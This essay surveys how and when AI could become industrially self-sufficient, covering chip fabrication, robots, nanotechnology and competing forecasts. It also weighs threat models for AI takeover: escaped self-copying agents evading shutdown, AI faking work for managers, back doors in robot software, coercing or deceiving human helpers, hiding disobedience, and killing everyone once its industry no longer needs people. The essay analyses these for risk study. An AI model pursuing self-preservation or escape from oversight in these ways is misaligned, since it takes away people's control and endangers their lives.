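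The AI would also need a way to make chips without today's supply chain. Byrnes suggests electron-beam lithography, which draws a chip's pattern bit by bit with a beam of electrons. It can draw finer detail than extreme ultraviolet light can print, and Byrnes thinks the machines would be far easier to build. But they are so slow that no company would fill huge warehouses with them to make ordinary chips, though an AI with no competitors might.

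Suppose one of these machines takes a week to draw one layer on one wafer, each chip needs 60 layers, and each wafer holds 60 chips. Replacing 1,000 chips a year would then take about 20 machines, or 200 if only one chip in ten worked. A small AI population could probably tolerate such slow printing, but it would also have to purify silicon and chemicals, make vacuum pumps, and rediscover much of what the fabs' engineers had known.

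### A race against wear

While the AI was learning to make chips, its existing ones would be wearing out. If they fail at a constant yearly rate *w*, a stock of *N*₀ chips falls to the smallest number the AI can manage with, *N*ₘ, after

$$t = \frac{1}{w}\ln\left(\frac{N_0}{N_m}\right)$$

years. The AI has to restart production before then. Suppose it begins with 10 million working chips and needs 10,000 robots to run mines, refineries and a simple chip factory. The table gives the number of years it would have. The failure rates come from AI Impacts' estimate of chip life (taken as six years on average), the chip faults in Meta's Llama 3 training, and the upper end of what Cao and colleagues observed in their second-hand GPUs.

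| Chips that fail each year | 1 chip per robot | 16 chips per robot | 500 chips per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 percent | 41 | 25 | 4 |
| 8 percent | 86 | 52 | 9 |
| 1 percent | 691 | 414 | 69 |

The time needed to restart production is much harder to estimate. Lee thought even people might need decades without the industry's experts. If the AI took 30 years, it would win at every failure rate with one chip per robot, at all but the highest rate with 16, and only at the lowest with 500. With 10,000 chips per robot, it could run only 1,000 of the 10,000 robots even on the first day.

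The table may underestimate how long the AI's chips would last, because it assumes that they wear out at the same rate whether or not they are in use. An AI that needed only 10,000 chips could run those and store the rest. At the highest failure rate, it would use up about 1,700 a year, and the stock would in theory last about 6,000 years. Circuit boards and power supplies would probably deteriorate in storage long before then, but the chips themselves would no longer set the deadline. Storage would help much less at 500 chips per robot, because half the stock would be in use from the start.

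The robots, however, might wear out long before the chips. In conversation with Cotra, Lee imagines one that works for only a week before a motor in its elbow gives out. Lee accepts that an AI needing a thousand bodies could cope by constantly repairing or replacing them, but thinks a society run by AI would need tens of millions. Replacement motors could come from warehouses at first. Later the robots would have to make their own, along with batteries, bearings and tools, and a failure to make any of these in time could end the project. It would help somewhat that motors are much easier to make than chips.

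If an AI could run skilled robots on a few chips each, AI Impacts' claim that killing everyone would be suicide for the AI looks too strong. The AI would have decades to work, a planet's worth of spare parts and nobody to interfere. But Byrnes's scenario assumes an AI that can already do almost any physical job through a crude robot, and no current system can. The scenario shows how little hardware such an AI might need, but it isn't evidence of how soon one will exist.

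### Taking over one country first

Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks, describes a route in which an AI builds its industry while people are still alive. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* assumes that neither overwhelmingly superior intelligence nor nanotechnology is possible. An AI gains power in one country and rules through human figureheads. It then has robots build more robots, many of them humanoid so that they can operate machines designed for people. The AI turns on the rest of the world only when this industry no longer needs people. Turchin considers chip factories the main difficulty and suggests the build-up might take around a year.

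Turchin's one-year timeline is hard to reconcile with the growth calculations. Turchin expects that the robot industry would have to grow to about the size of the world economy. If its industry doubled every year, a country that started with a quarter of world output would take two years to reach that size, and one that started with 1 percent would take nearly seven. Those doublings begin only once machines can do all the work, and building a single chip factory normally takes more than a year.

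Turchin thinks the AI would also have to hide the industry, because it would be most exposed to foreign attack during the build-up. Turchin concedes that this could be difficult, since underground factories would be easier to hide but would lose sunlight as a source of power. The delay would also give other AI systems time to take over other countries.

Turchin argues that an AI could kill everyone, and itself, without any robots. It could also rule the world without them if it made people do the work. It would need an independent robot industry only if it wanted to outlast people. Its plan would then resemble the cautious one that AI Impacts describes, in which the AI first builds an industry that can run without people.

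### Microscopic and biological machines

Robots and factories are large, slow to build and easy to see. Many older scenarios, including Yudkowsky's, therefore relied on nanotechnology, or machines on the scale of molecules. If an AI could make microscopic machines that copied themselves and built whatever it needed, it might skip most of the industry that Turchin describes.

The case for such machines starts with biology. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe algae as tiny solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day. Algae contain ribosomes, which assemble proteins from genetic instructions. Some proteins help to make other materials, such as bone and wood. Yudkowsky and Soares expect engineers to improve on these designs because engineers can change everything at once, while natural selection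 mostly works through small changes that are each immediately useful. They also cite Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992) for calculations of tiny factories that could double every hour.

Almost all the time would go into developing the first working machine, because copying it would be quick. A machine the size of a bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, and 60 doublings would turn it into about a tonne of machines. That would take two and a half days at one doubling an hour, or two months at one a day, provided the raw materials last.

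Yudkowsky and Soares guess that this would not take long, since they think it would mostly take thinking, plus a fairly short period of experiments. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that Yudkowsky greatly underestimates the difficulty, because the work takes focused physical research that today would require leading laboratories run by people. Experiments on other subjects would teach an AI little about the details of nanobots. If so, an AI taking the shortcut would at first depend on people, who might notice what the research was for and stop it.

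Drexler argues in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that deep learning has already produced breakthroughs in protein engineering that open a path to molecular machinery. An AI that can design proteins quickly could consider many more designs, but it would still need to make the proteins, test them and combine them into a machine that could copy itself.

Algae are also an imperfect precedent. They prove that microscopic machines can copy themselves, but *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA* notes that nothing in nature similarly proves that complex manufacturing with atomic precision is possible. According to *Grey goo is unlikely*, very small machines can't keep one part much hotter than another, so they can't melt and extrude material as most 3D printers do. Machines made largely of a rare element would have trouble finding more of it outside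 a controlled environment. Even algae and bacteria often stop growing for lack of iron.

An AI would also need hardware to run on, and no kind of algae can replace a chip factory. Byrnes suggests using robots to tend vats that grow brain-like computing devices from materials as common as plants and oxygen. Human brains show that matter of this kind can support intelligence, but not how to grow a device that runs an existing AI model or how long it would take to invent one.

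Cotra considers a mixed route in which AI systems in a data centre direct people and robots in biology laboratories until they produce small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Cotra finds it hard to argue that this is very unlikely. Lee agrees that enough clever AI systems would probably find something that worked, but thinks it could take decades to develop.

Very little research exists that could settle the question. Denain and Ho (2026) observe in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but hardly anyone has worked out how difficult particular technologies would be to develop. They regard comparisons with fast-breeding fruit flies, which Forethought also uses, as weak evidence. They would like researchers to set out a plausible engineering path to a technology such as nanotechnology, then ask how quickly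 AI workers of a stated ability and speed could follow it.

The one public example they could think of is Binder's work on energy, which includes a minimal solar power system that could double within weeks if robot labour were plentiful. Electricity might therefore stop being a limit for an AI in Byrnes's scenario once it has many robots. The example doesn't show how long nanotechnology would take. Yudkowsky and Soares's own argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology arriving quickly, and the takeover scenario in their book assumes no general ability to build things atom by atom.

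## Forecasts of when AI could do without people

Several forecasters have estimated when AI could become industrially self-sufficient, although nobody has worked out how hard some of the necessary technologies would be to develop. The sharpest disagreement is in a June 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, where Cotra and Lee discussed when AI systems could go on multiplying after every human had died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years and about 50 percent by 2076, with a 10 to 20 percent chance that it will never be possible.

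### Lee's case for decades

Lee has reported on delivery robots and driverless cars, and both spread more slowly than people expected. Six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University in Virginia to see robots made by the company Starship, boxes on wheels that deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, maintenance staff and thin profits slowed them down, and he doesn't think they lacked any major technology.

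Driverless cars had a different problem, which was that nobody could predict how long it would take to remove the remaining errors. Lee recalls that ten years ago the software of Waymo, Google's sister company, already handled 99 percent of cases correctly. People hoped progress would continue to 99.99 percent, but that meant cutting errors a hundredfold. Waymo's cars now work, but the company still needs years to build enough of them and win regulators' approval. Even then, as Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* points out, driverless cars need some human help.

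Humanoid robots are further off. Lee says a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. His median of fifty years leaves 30 to 40 years for inventing the prototype, or for automating whatever work is left when robots are common.

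People may keep doing some work for a long time because automating it isn't profitable. For most tasks, a simple robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, and it can do nearly all of the work if a person sets a box of parts next to it. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job, hire a person for the rest, and then expand that arrangement.

The arithmetic can support Lee's argument. Suppose a job costs $50,000 a year in wages. Automating 99 percent of it saves $49,500 a year, and automating the last 1 percent saves only $500 more. A $20,000 humanoid robot bought to do that last 1 percent would take 40 years to pay for itself. But a robot that could do the leftover work of 100 such jobs in one factory would pay for itself in about five months. Lee's argument is therefore strongest for odd jobs that are far apart, such as those at remote mines,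 or too varied for one robot.

Lee also wonders whether some abilities of the human body, such as healing a cut finger, have no equivalent in steel and plastic. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine with a bird's energy efficiency that can land on a branch. This is a better argument against copying the human hand than against doing without people, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs for clumsy robots, as Lee suggests.

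### Cotra's case for about ten years

Cotra thinks control software limits humanoid robots more than their bodies do, and that the same was true of driverless cars. If so, better software would quickly make existing robots more useful, and software could improve much faster than factories can be built.

Cotra also expects robots to progress from machines that do one job to general ones, whose software learns many physical jobs together and can cope with unfamiliar ones. She expects them to follow the path of earlier software. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned coding, conversation, essay writing and history at around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of text. A similar shift in robotics would weaken Lee's argument about the last 1 percent, since nobody would need a separate business case for automating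 each odd job. But language models had the internet to learn from, and as Brooks argues, robots have no comparable record of touch.

The shortage of AI chips gives companies a reason to try automating chip production. In a January 2026 essay on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra estimated that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once machines could do the work. She argued that the industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology, and that AI companies could take over suppliers' work if the suppliers were slow to automate. This reasoning fits chip designers better than mines and electric utilities, which are heavily regulated in many countries.

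Robot production could grow fast enough to fit Cotra's forecast. She thinks a reasonably large AI civilisation would need millions of bodies. Market researchers expect shipments of roughly 55,000 humanoids in 2026. If shipments doubled every year, they would reach 3.5 million in 2032 and pass 100 million in 2037. Lee accepts that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable once it gets going, but he doesn't think repair costs are predictable.

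Growth at that pace would still be hard to sustain. Epoch AI warns that going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. It also sees some evidence that the pace could continue, because manufacturers have not yet invested much in automated production lines and could do so if demand grew.

### Signs to watch, and events since June

Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. He would also watch their abilities, cost and ease of repair. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people would keep an essential role.

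Cotra would move her forecast later if general-purpose robot control stagnated over the next couple of years, or if machines of any kind failed to take over more of the AI production stack. She would also like to know why robot hands are still poor, and whether someone could build a great one for $100 million or whether nobody knows how.

Shipments of humanoids nearly quadrupled in a year even by the lowest count, which supports Cotra's view. But most of those sales came before the debate, and relatively few of the robots appear to do factory or warehouse work. Without published breakdown rates, it is hard to tell whether repairs, Lee's main worry, have become easier. Cotra also wanted to track the number of human workers in the stack, but no one has published that count.

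The biggest change has been in software. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much extra research labour this implies. AI progress comes from more computing and from better algorithms. If each provided half of past progress, then doubling the total without speeding up the growth of computing means improving algorithms three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour, *L*, and computing for experiments, *E*. In a simple model that weights them equally, the rate of improvement *r* follows

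$$r \propto \sqrt{L E}$$

If the computing available for experiments stays the same, tripling *r* takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times the labour at first, rising to perhaps ten times as the easy ideas run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

Cotra's ten-year forecast assumes large gains in AI's general intelligence, so faster AI research makes that part of it more plausible. Faster research has much less bearing on motors, mines or repairs. The evidence is also hard to check because, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying they could help competitors.

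Data from other companies point to slower progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. A common measure of AI's abilities is how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts implied. Progress could be fast on clear-cut benchmark tasks even while it was slow on messy everyday ones, and repair work is very messy.

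### How long capable AI would still need people

A single date for "powerful AI" hides the period in which AI can do most mental work but still needs people to do physical work. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, separates the two by asking what would happen if all the people in a sector stopped working. Let *h* be the share of the sector's output that would be lost, and *a* the share that would be lost if the AI systems were removed instead. Cotra's three levels are then:

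- Adequacy, when *h* first falls below 100 percent. Machines can produce something without people, however slowly.
- Parity, when *a* first exceeds *h*. The sector would lose more without AI than without people.
- Supremacy, when *h* falls below zero. Output would rise if people left, as it would for a team trying to win as many chess games as possible per dollar.

Farming has not reached adequacy, the first level, because machines without farmers would produce nothing, even though farmers would lose well over 90 percent of their yields without modern machines. No sector can lose more than 100 percent of its output, so AI can't reach parity before it reaches adequacy.

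Cotra applies these levels to AI research and to AI production, which gives six milestones. In April 2026 she expected adequacy in research within a couple of years, and would not have been totally shocked to learn it had already happened. Her medians for parity were early 2030 in research and mid 2032 in production. She expected research supremacy within a year of research parity. According to Planned Obsolescence, the resulting AI systems would need far less data to learn physical skills, so reaching the production milestones would mainly require deploying AI and building enough robots.

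After parity in research, AI systems would contribute more than people to improving AI. But until adequacy in production, the supply of new chips would stop if people stopped working. The gap between the research and production milestones is therefore an estimate of how long capable AI would still need people. Cotra's dates for parity in research and parity in production are about two and a half years apart.

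Self-sufficiency requires somewhat more than adequacy. Chip factories that produced 5 percent of their usual output without people would be adequate, but the AI population would still shrink if chips wore out faster than the factories could replace them. This may help explain why Cotra's median date for self-sufficiency is later than her median for parity in production. She repeated in June that she gives even odds of self-sufficiency within ten years. Self-sufficiency also requires AI systems to keep growing indefinitely, find new materials and withstand disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

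In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives somewhat later dates. The medians are early 2031 for parity in research and late 2034 for parity in production and war combined. The second milestone covers mining, manufacturing and construction as well as strategy, logistics and weapons research, so it is closer than Cotra's to a situation in which people are alive and fighting back.

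Greenblatt also explains why subtracting one median from another exaggerates the wait. Suppose two breakthroughs must happen in sequence, and each has a 60 percent chance of taking two years and a 40 percent chance of taking ten. The median date for the first is two years from now. There is only a 36 percent chance that both will take two years, so the median date for the second is 12 years from now. The medians are ten years apart, although the most likely wait between the breakthroughs is two years. For a different pair of milestones, Greenblatt estimates a wait of about 1.75 years, although the medians are 3.5 years apart. If the same ratio applied to Cotra's dates, her expected wait would be little more than a year.

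That agrees with her earlier interview with 80,000 Hours. She expected AI to outperform the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s, and to be able to run and repair chip factories and gather raw materials perhaps a year or two later. People might build the first robots under AI's direction. Lee thinks this period would last much longer. In the debate, he said AI could in theory run a whole society by directing willing people a decade or more before robots could affordably replace them.

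### Other dates and what they measure

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, gives some of the earliest dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI, similar to Cotra's parity in research. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

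Neither milestone requires robots. Adding Cotra's gap of two and a half years to 2027 would put parity in production at around 2030, but the gap might be shorter if very capable AI also speeds up robotics. It might also be longer, because Cotra's expectation of quick adoption relies partly on earlier AI systems having already automated much of the supply chain. If capable AI arrives sooner, less of that automation will have happened and fewer robots will exist.

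The group's best-known scenario, AI 2027, does cover industry. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises its first part, in which AI passes human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. In the worse of the scenario's two endings, AI systems then build a robot economy with people's cooperation and kill nearly everyone in mid-2030. That leaves roughly two and a half years in which superintelligent AI has reason to keep people alive. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the group's later scenario, AI 2040, a wish list, so it isn't a forecast.

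Most people outside this group expect a longer wait. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. According to *career decisions if you take agi seriously*, the researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The question was whether someone could build such machines, not whether companies would use them. When Grace and colleagues asked instead about automating every occupation, the median answer was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two answers are hard to reconcile.

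*Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected "general AI" in July 2033. The site's definition includes one physical test, assembling a complicated model car from instructions, which is far easier than running a mine. A writer at Epoch AI gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He gives the same chance that it will actually be doing at least half of those jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to.

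| Forecaster | Milestone | Does it include physical work? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can do all white-collar work | No | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Metaculus users | "General AI" | One test | July 2033 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs | No | 50 percent by 2034 |
| Redwood Research | Parity in AI production and war | Yes | Median of late 2034 |
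| Cotra | Industrial self-sufficiency | Yes | More likely than not by 2036 |
| Surveyed AI researchers | Machines can outperform people at every task | Yes | 50 percent by 2047 |
| Lee | Industrial self-sufficiency | Yes | 50 percent by 2076 |

Only Cotra and Lee forecast the same event. In the table, forecasts that involve physical work don't always have later dates, because forecasters disagree about software as well as robots.

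### How far to trust the dates

These forecasts can change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. Three months later, METR's report helped to move Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher from around 2030 to 2027. The forecasters inferred from it a speed-up that even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance. It is sensible to change a forecast after surprising evidence, but medians that can move this much in a few months are only a rough guide.

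Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code in 2027, but it could do so by 2023. Lee's forecasts for delivery robots and driverless cars were too early. This is a small and selective set of cases, but it suggests that people have underestimated progress in software and overestimated how fast machines spread through the physical world, and industrial self-sufficiency requires both kinds of progress.

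Agreement among the forecasters with early dates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their forecasts are not independent. These forecasters rely on much of the same evidence, and in her November post Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra suggests why further argument has not brought the two sides together. People who expect slow change have seen many inventions, from television to the internet, arrive without a visible jump in economic growth. People who expect fast change look further back, to when growth was much slower than today's 2 percent a year, and see no reason for it to stay at 2 percent once machines can make more machines. Sceptics think enthusiasts always overlook bottlenecks, while enthusiasts think sceptics assume bottlenecks without checking how much they would slow change.

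On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that AI 2027's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that adding detail makes a story less likely to come true as a whole. A detailed scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent and which steps it depends on, but not that those steps are likely.

Some forecasters think a crisis could come long before any of these dates for automated industry. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, who sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or the government will fall. *Quickly, There's No Time* calls it unlikely but realistic that humanity could pass the point of no return during 2027. Almost nobody expects robots to run the mines and chip factories by then, so a loss of control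 that early would have to happen while AI still depended on people.

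## Arguments over which stage is the point of no return

If AI systems took control in 2027, people would still be running the power stations and making the chips. Whether the takeover could last would depend on how much power that work gave people. Some writers think it would give them a great deal, so they place the point of no return at or near full closure. Others think people could lose control much earlier, perhaps before AI can pay for its own servers.

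### Digital self-sufficiency

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation*, places the danger at the stage when AI systems can copy themselves, pay their way and adapt without help. Segerie argues that people could not remove every copy of such a system, and that the surviving copies would be the ones best at avoiding removal, so natural selection would favour AI over humans. Segerie concludes that people have to act before such an AI gets loose, and proposes an international treaty to stop the technology spreading.

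The first claim is plausible, given how long the Conficker worm survived efforts to remove it. But Conficker never came close to taking over the world, and a critic of Segerie's argument doubts that escaped AI systems would either, because they would constantly be fighting off attempts to find them and shut them down. The critic is much more worried about the millions of other models, some of them possibly misaligned, that companies would meanwhile be deliberately deploying on sensitive work such as improving AI itself.

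Escaped agents would also have to compete with these models for customers. An agent that earned $1,300 a month and spent $1,000 would start losing money in less than five months if better models halved the price of its work every year and its costs stayed the same. It could switch to a newer model only if a developer released one it could download or if it stole one.

One participant in the discussion answers that an agent whose only goal is to clone itself doesn't have to beat anybody if it can cover its costs. That is a good reason to expect some copies to survive, but it doesn't show that they would gain power. Another commenter on Segerie's post considers the argument from natural selection fairly weak. Selection favors whatever lasts, and the copies that last may be quiet ones that are cheap to run and that nobody bothers to remove.

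Surviving copies could still make it harder to halt AI development. Governments can find a company through its employees and offices, which a scattered population of agents would not have. If the agents could improve themselves, they might keep doing so during a pause that every company obeyed, though with far less computing power than a leading developer. Digital self-sufficiency might therefore be the point after which people can no longer get rid of rogue AI completely, though that is a much smaller loss than losing control of the world.

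### Control while people do the physical work

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI systems without bodies could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes that the systems want to do this and work together, and asks whether they would succeed. The argument can be set out in three premises:

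1. The computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year.
2. That many skilled workers could earn money, recruit human allies and obtain servers that people could not easily shut down.
3. From there, they could build, seize or disable enough weapons to overpower every army.

If all three hold, AI could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people and long before it could make its own chips.

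Several hundred million copies would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. That is far more than the roughly 7 million digital workers that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI. But Karnofsky's figure was for around 2036, and even a few million skilled workers who always acted together would be a formidable opponent.

Karnofsky uses the second premise to answer the suggestion that people could just unplug the servers. The AI systems would need at least one safe base. Human allies could rent the property in their own names, or the systems could take over a company's servers while faking the work its managers expected to see. A base might also survive in the open if it became dangerous enough that governments hesitated to attack it, as they do with many small countries today.

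Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, did not accept the third premise, even for an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. A large factory would need permits, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and know what the factory was for. Workers would realise they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. A factory on a remote island would first need ports and airports, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small hidden workshops could make rifles but not the heavy equipment for a world war.

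This is a good reply to the idea that an AI could start with only money and build an army, but in Karnofsky's main scenario people do most of the building because it is profitable. Companies give AI systems a role in major decisions and perhaps control of robots, while armies let them operate drones. The factory has its permits, and its workers know they are making delivery robots but don't know that the software has a back door.

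Lee accepts that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, so he proposes keeping it away from weapons and other key infrastructure. Karnofsky thinks a world with few AI systems could be even more dangerous in some ways, because an AI that escaped could copy itself with little competition for server space. But that AI would also have fewer robots and weapons within reach, so Lee's precaution would probably still help.

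AI systems that took control would then have to keep it. Cotra considers it plausible that they could do so while relying on people for key physical tasks. One objection is that workers could strike, sabotage equipment or help the other side, and that sabotage as simple as cutting a cable doesn't require outthinking a superintelligence.

History suggests that people have real power over a government that needs their work, but that this power is hard to use. Around 1900, roughly a thousand officials of the Indian Civil Service, most of them British, oversaw nearly 300 million people, relying on Indian soldiers, clerks and farmers. The government depended on millions of Indians for generations, but they did not control it. Gandhi led a mass campaign of non-cooperation from 1920, but independence came only in 1947, after a world war had drained Britain. An AI government might also be much better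 than a colonial one at finding strike organisers.

An AI might not need to use force. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, gives two reasons an AI might want power over people: to use their labour and to stop them interfering. Both apply mainly in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where an AI is strong enough to control people but not so strong that it can do the work itself and has little to fear from them. In this zone, trade may be more attractive than violence, because people could retaliate against an attack with help from other AI systems.

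Karnofsky doubts that other AI systems would help much against an attacking AI, since they might side with it. If Bales is right about trade, though, people's physical work would make violence less likely but might not keep people in charge. Well-paid workers have little reason to strike, and an AI could use its wealth both to hire them and to gain political influence.

### Dependence on a few people

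Strikes become less effective as machines take over more of the work. Cotra argues that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, it could pay, persuade or threaten enough of them to overcome a general refusal to work. In her debate with Lee, she expected weaker milestones like this one to be more directly relevant to policy than full self-sufficiency.

The number of jobs matters less than how many people could do them. If an AI has *n* jobs to fill and *Q* people are able to do them, the share it must win over is

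$$\frac{n}{Q}$$

Suppose the AI still needs people for 1,000 jobs. If billions of people could do them, fewer than one in a million would have to cooperate. If only 2,000 people know how, the AI would need half of them. It could enlarge the pool by training people or talking them through the work, though this would be easier for some jobs than for others.

Lee replies that the people needed will be numerous and scattered, because somebody has to be at each remote mine and telephone pole. Distance does matter. Suppose each qualified person has a 10 percent chance of cooperating, and each of 1,000 essential sites has 20 such people nearby. The chance that nobody near a given site cooperates is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so roughly 120 sites would have no helper. With 100 qualified people near each site, the chance that every site has at least one helper is 97 percent.

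The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but both sides would try to change that. Unions and governments could organise a refusal, while an AI could threaten whole towns or fly in helpers from elsewhere. Lee's reply is therefore strongest for jobs that are both remote and highly skilled. It is also about when the number will become small, and doesn't challenge Cotra's view of what would happen if it did.

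A small workforce has a drawback for the AI too. If it depends on ten specialists, each of them can do enormous damage by leaving or by making one deliberate mistake. A government that knew who they were could protect, move or arrest them. The AI would probably want many more helpers than it needed, and would have to keep their identities secret.

### Full closure

Full closure removes the need for helpers, and the case for treating it as the point of no return is the easiest to state:

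1. An AI that wants to survive will not kill the people who keep its hardware running.
2. Before full closure, it needs such people.
3. After full closure, people who refuse to work deprive it of nothing essential.

Such an AI would therefore defeat its own purposes if it killed everyone before closure, and a strike would be useless after closure. Cotra and AI Impacts both hold the first claim.

Premise 2 is open to doubt. If an AI could live on salvage until it learned to make its own hardware, as Byrnes suggests, it could kill everyone some time before closure without endangering itself. But people who could no longer harm an AI by going on strike might still be able to bomb its factories, so the point of no return could also come later.

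Owners could still stop a fully closed industry if its machines obeyed them. The danger comes from closure combined with AI systems that would disobey, and an AI could hide its willingness to disobey. Cotra warns against waiting for obvious self-sufficiency before taking safety measures, partly because AI systems might become self-sufficient in secret, with help from people they had deceived or coerced. She suggests watching for the steps a misaligned AI would have to take to depend less on people.

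Other writers want to preserve AI's dependence on people. In an earlier essay, Lee argued that people should stay in control of the physical world, and some of his readers at Understanding AI suggested ways to ensure this. One proposal would ban robots dexterous enough to maintain themselves. Another would let repair robots take orders only from a person on site, who could supervise up to ten. Under that rule, an industry with 10 million robots would need at least a million human operators, so it would never reach the stage that worries Cotra.

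The first reader objected that inspectors can't easily tell whether a robot has a hidden wireless link, but that dexterity is harder to hide. Either rule would also be expensive. Countries and companies that broke it could produce more cheaply, so governments would have to enforce it almost everywhere.

Yamakawa, who sees AI's dependence on people as bargaining power, asked several language models in 2024 how hard it would be for AI to become self-sufficient. Their answers suggested that it might take more than a century with current technology, but that human help could make it much faster. The answers are poor evidence of how long it would take, but they illustrate how people could use their help to bargain with AI.

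Under this bargain, people lose their leverage once they have helped an AI reach full closure, because it no longer needs to keep its promises to them. If people foresee this, they have a reason to withhold the last essential technology indefinitely, and the AI has a reason to get it another way. A lasting arrangement would need some guarantee other than the AI's need for people's labour, such as AI systems that care about keeping their word.

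### Losing control before AI can support itself

According to the most pessimistic arguments, the point of no return could come before AI pays its own bills or makes its own chips. In Kokotajlo's examples, people keep the physical means to stop AI but lose the will or ability to use them.

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that represents only its author's views, explains how this could happen. People give the most capable AI systems access to everything because the systems are useful. Those who insist on understanding every decision lose out to those who don't. By the time a system is capable enough to be dangerous, it already runs much of the economy, and removing it would do serious harm.

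The essay describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good AI systems. At one, staff study every recommendation before acting on it, while the other acts immediately and makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day. If the AI really is better than human traders, the careless firm makes much more money. The essay also describes a hypothetical hospital where AI has raised the number of lives saved each week from 100 to 200. Taking the AI away would now seem like killing 100 patients a week, even though the hospital had recently managed without it.

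Competition sometimes punishes carelessness. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes and nearly destroyed it. Visible failures like that give companies a reason to supervise their systems, but the industry did not go back to trading by hand. A misaligned AI that performed well until it was ready to act would give companies no such warning.

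In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence without any AI setting out to take it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI replaces human labour and thought, they would need people less. AI would also produce more of the culture that shapes what people want, and do more of the work of government. Losses in each area would make it harder to resist losses in the others.

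Physical dependence would weaken part of this argument. A state that still needed millions of electricians, miners and technicians would have a practical reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. People who had lost office jobs would have less to bargain with, unless they could retrain. The incentive that Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing would weaken gradually as robots improved, and might last until near full closure. But a government could look after the workers it needed without giving them any say in its decisions.

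*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* questions whether everyone would lose power this way. Even if people no longer earned wages, some would own the companies and receive the profits, and governments could tax income earned by AI systems. The heads of the leading states and AI companies would have strong reason to ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and there would be few enough of them to coordinate. On this view, power is much more likely to become concentrated in a small group, unless the AI is misaligned. Because the process is gradual, people could also respond to problems as they emerged.

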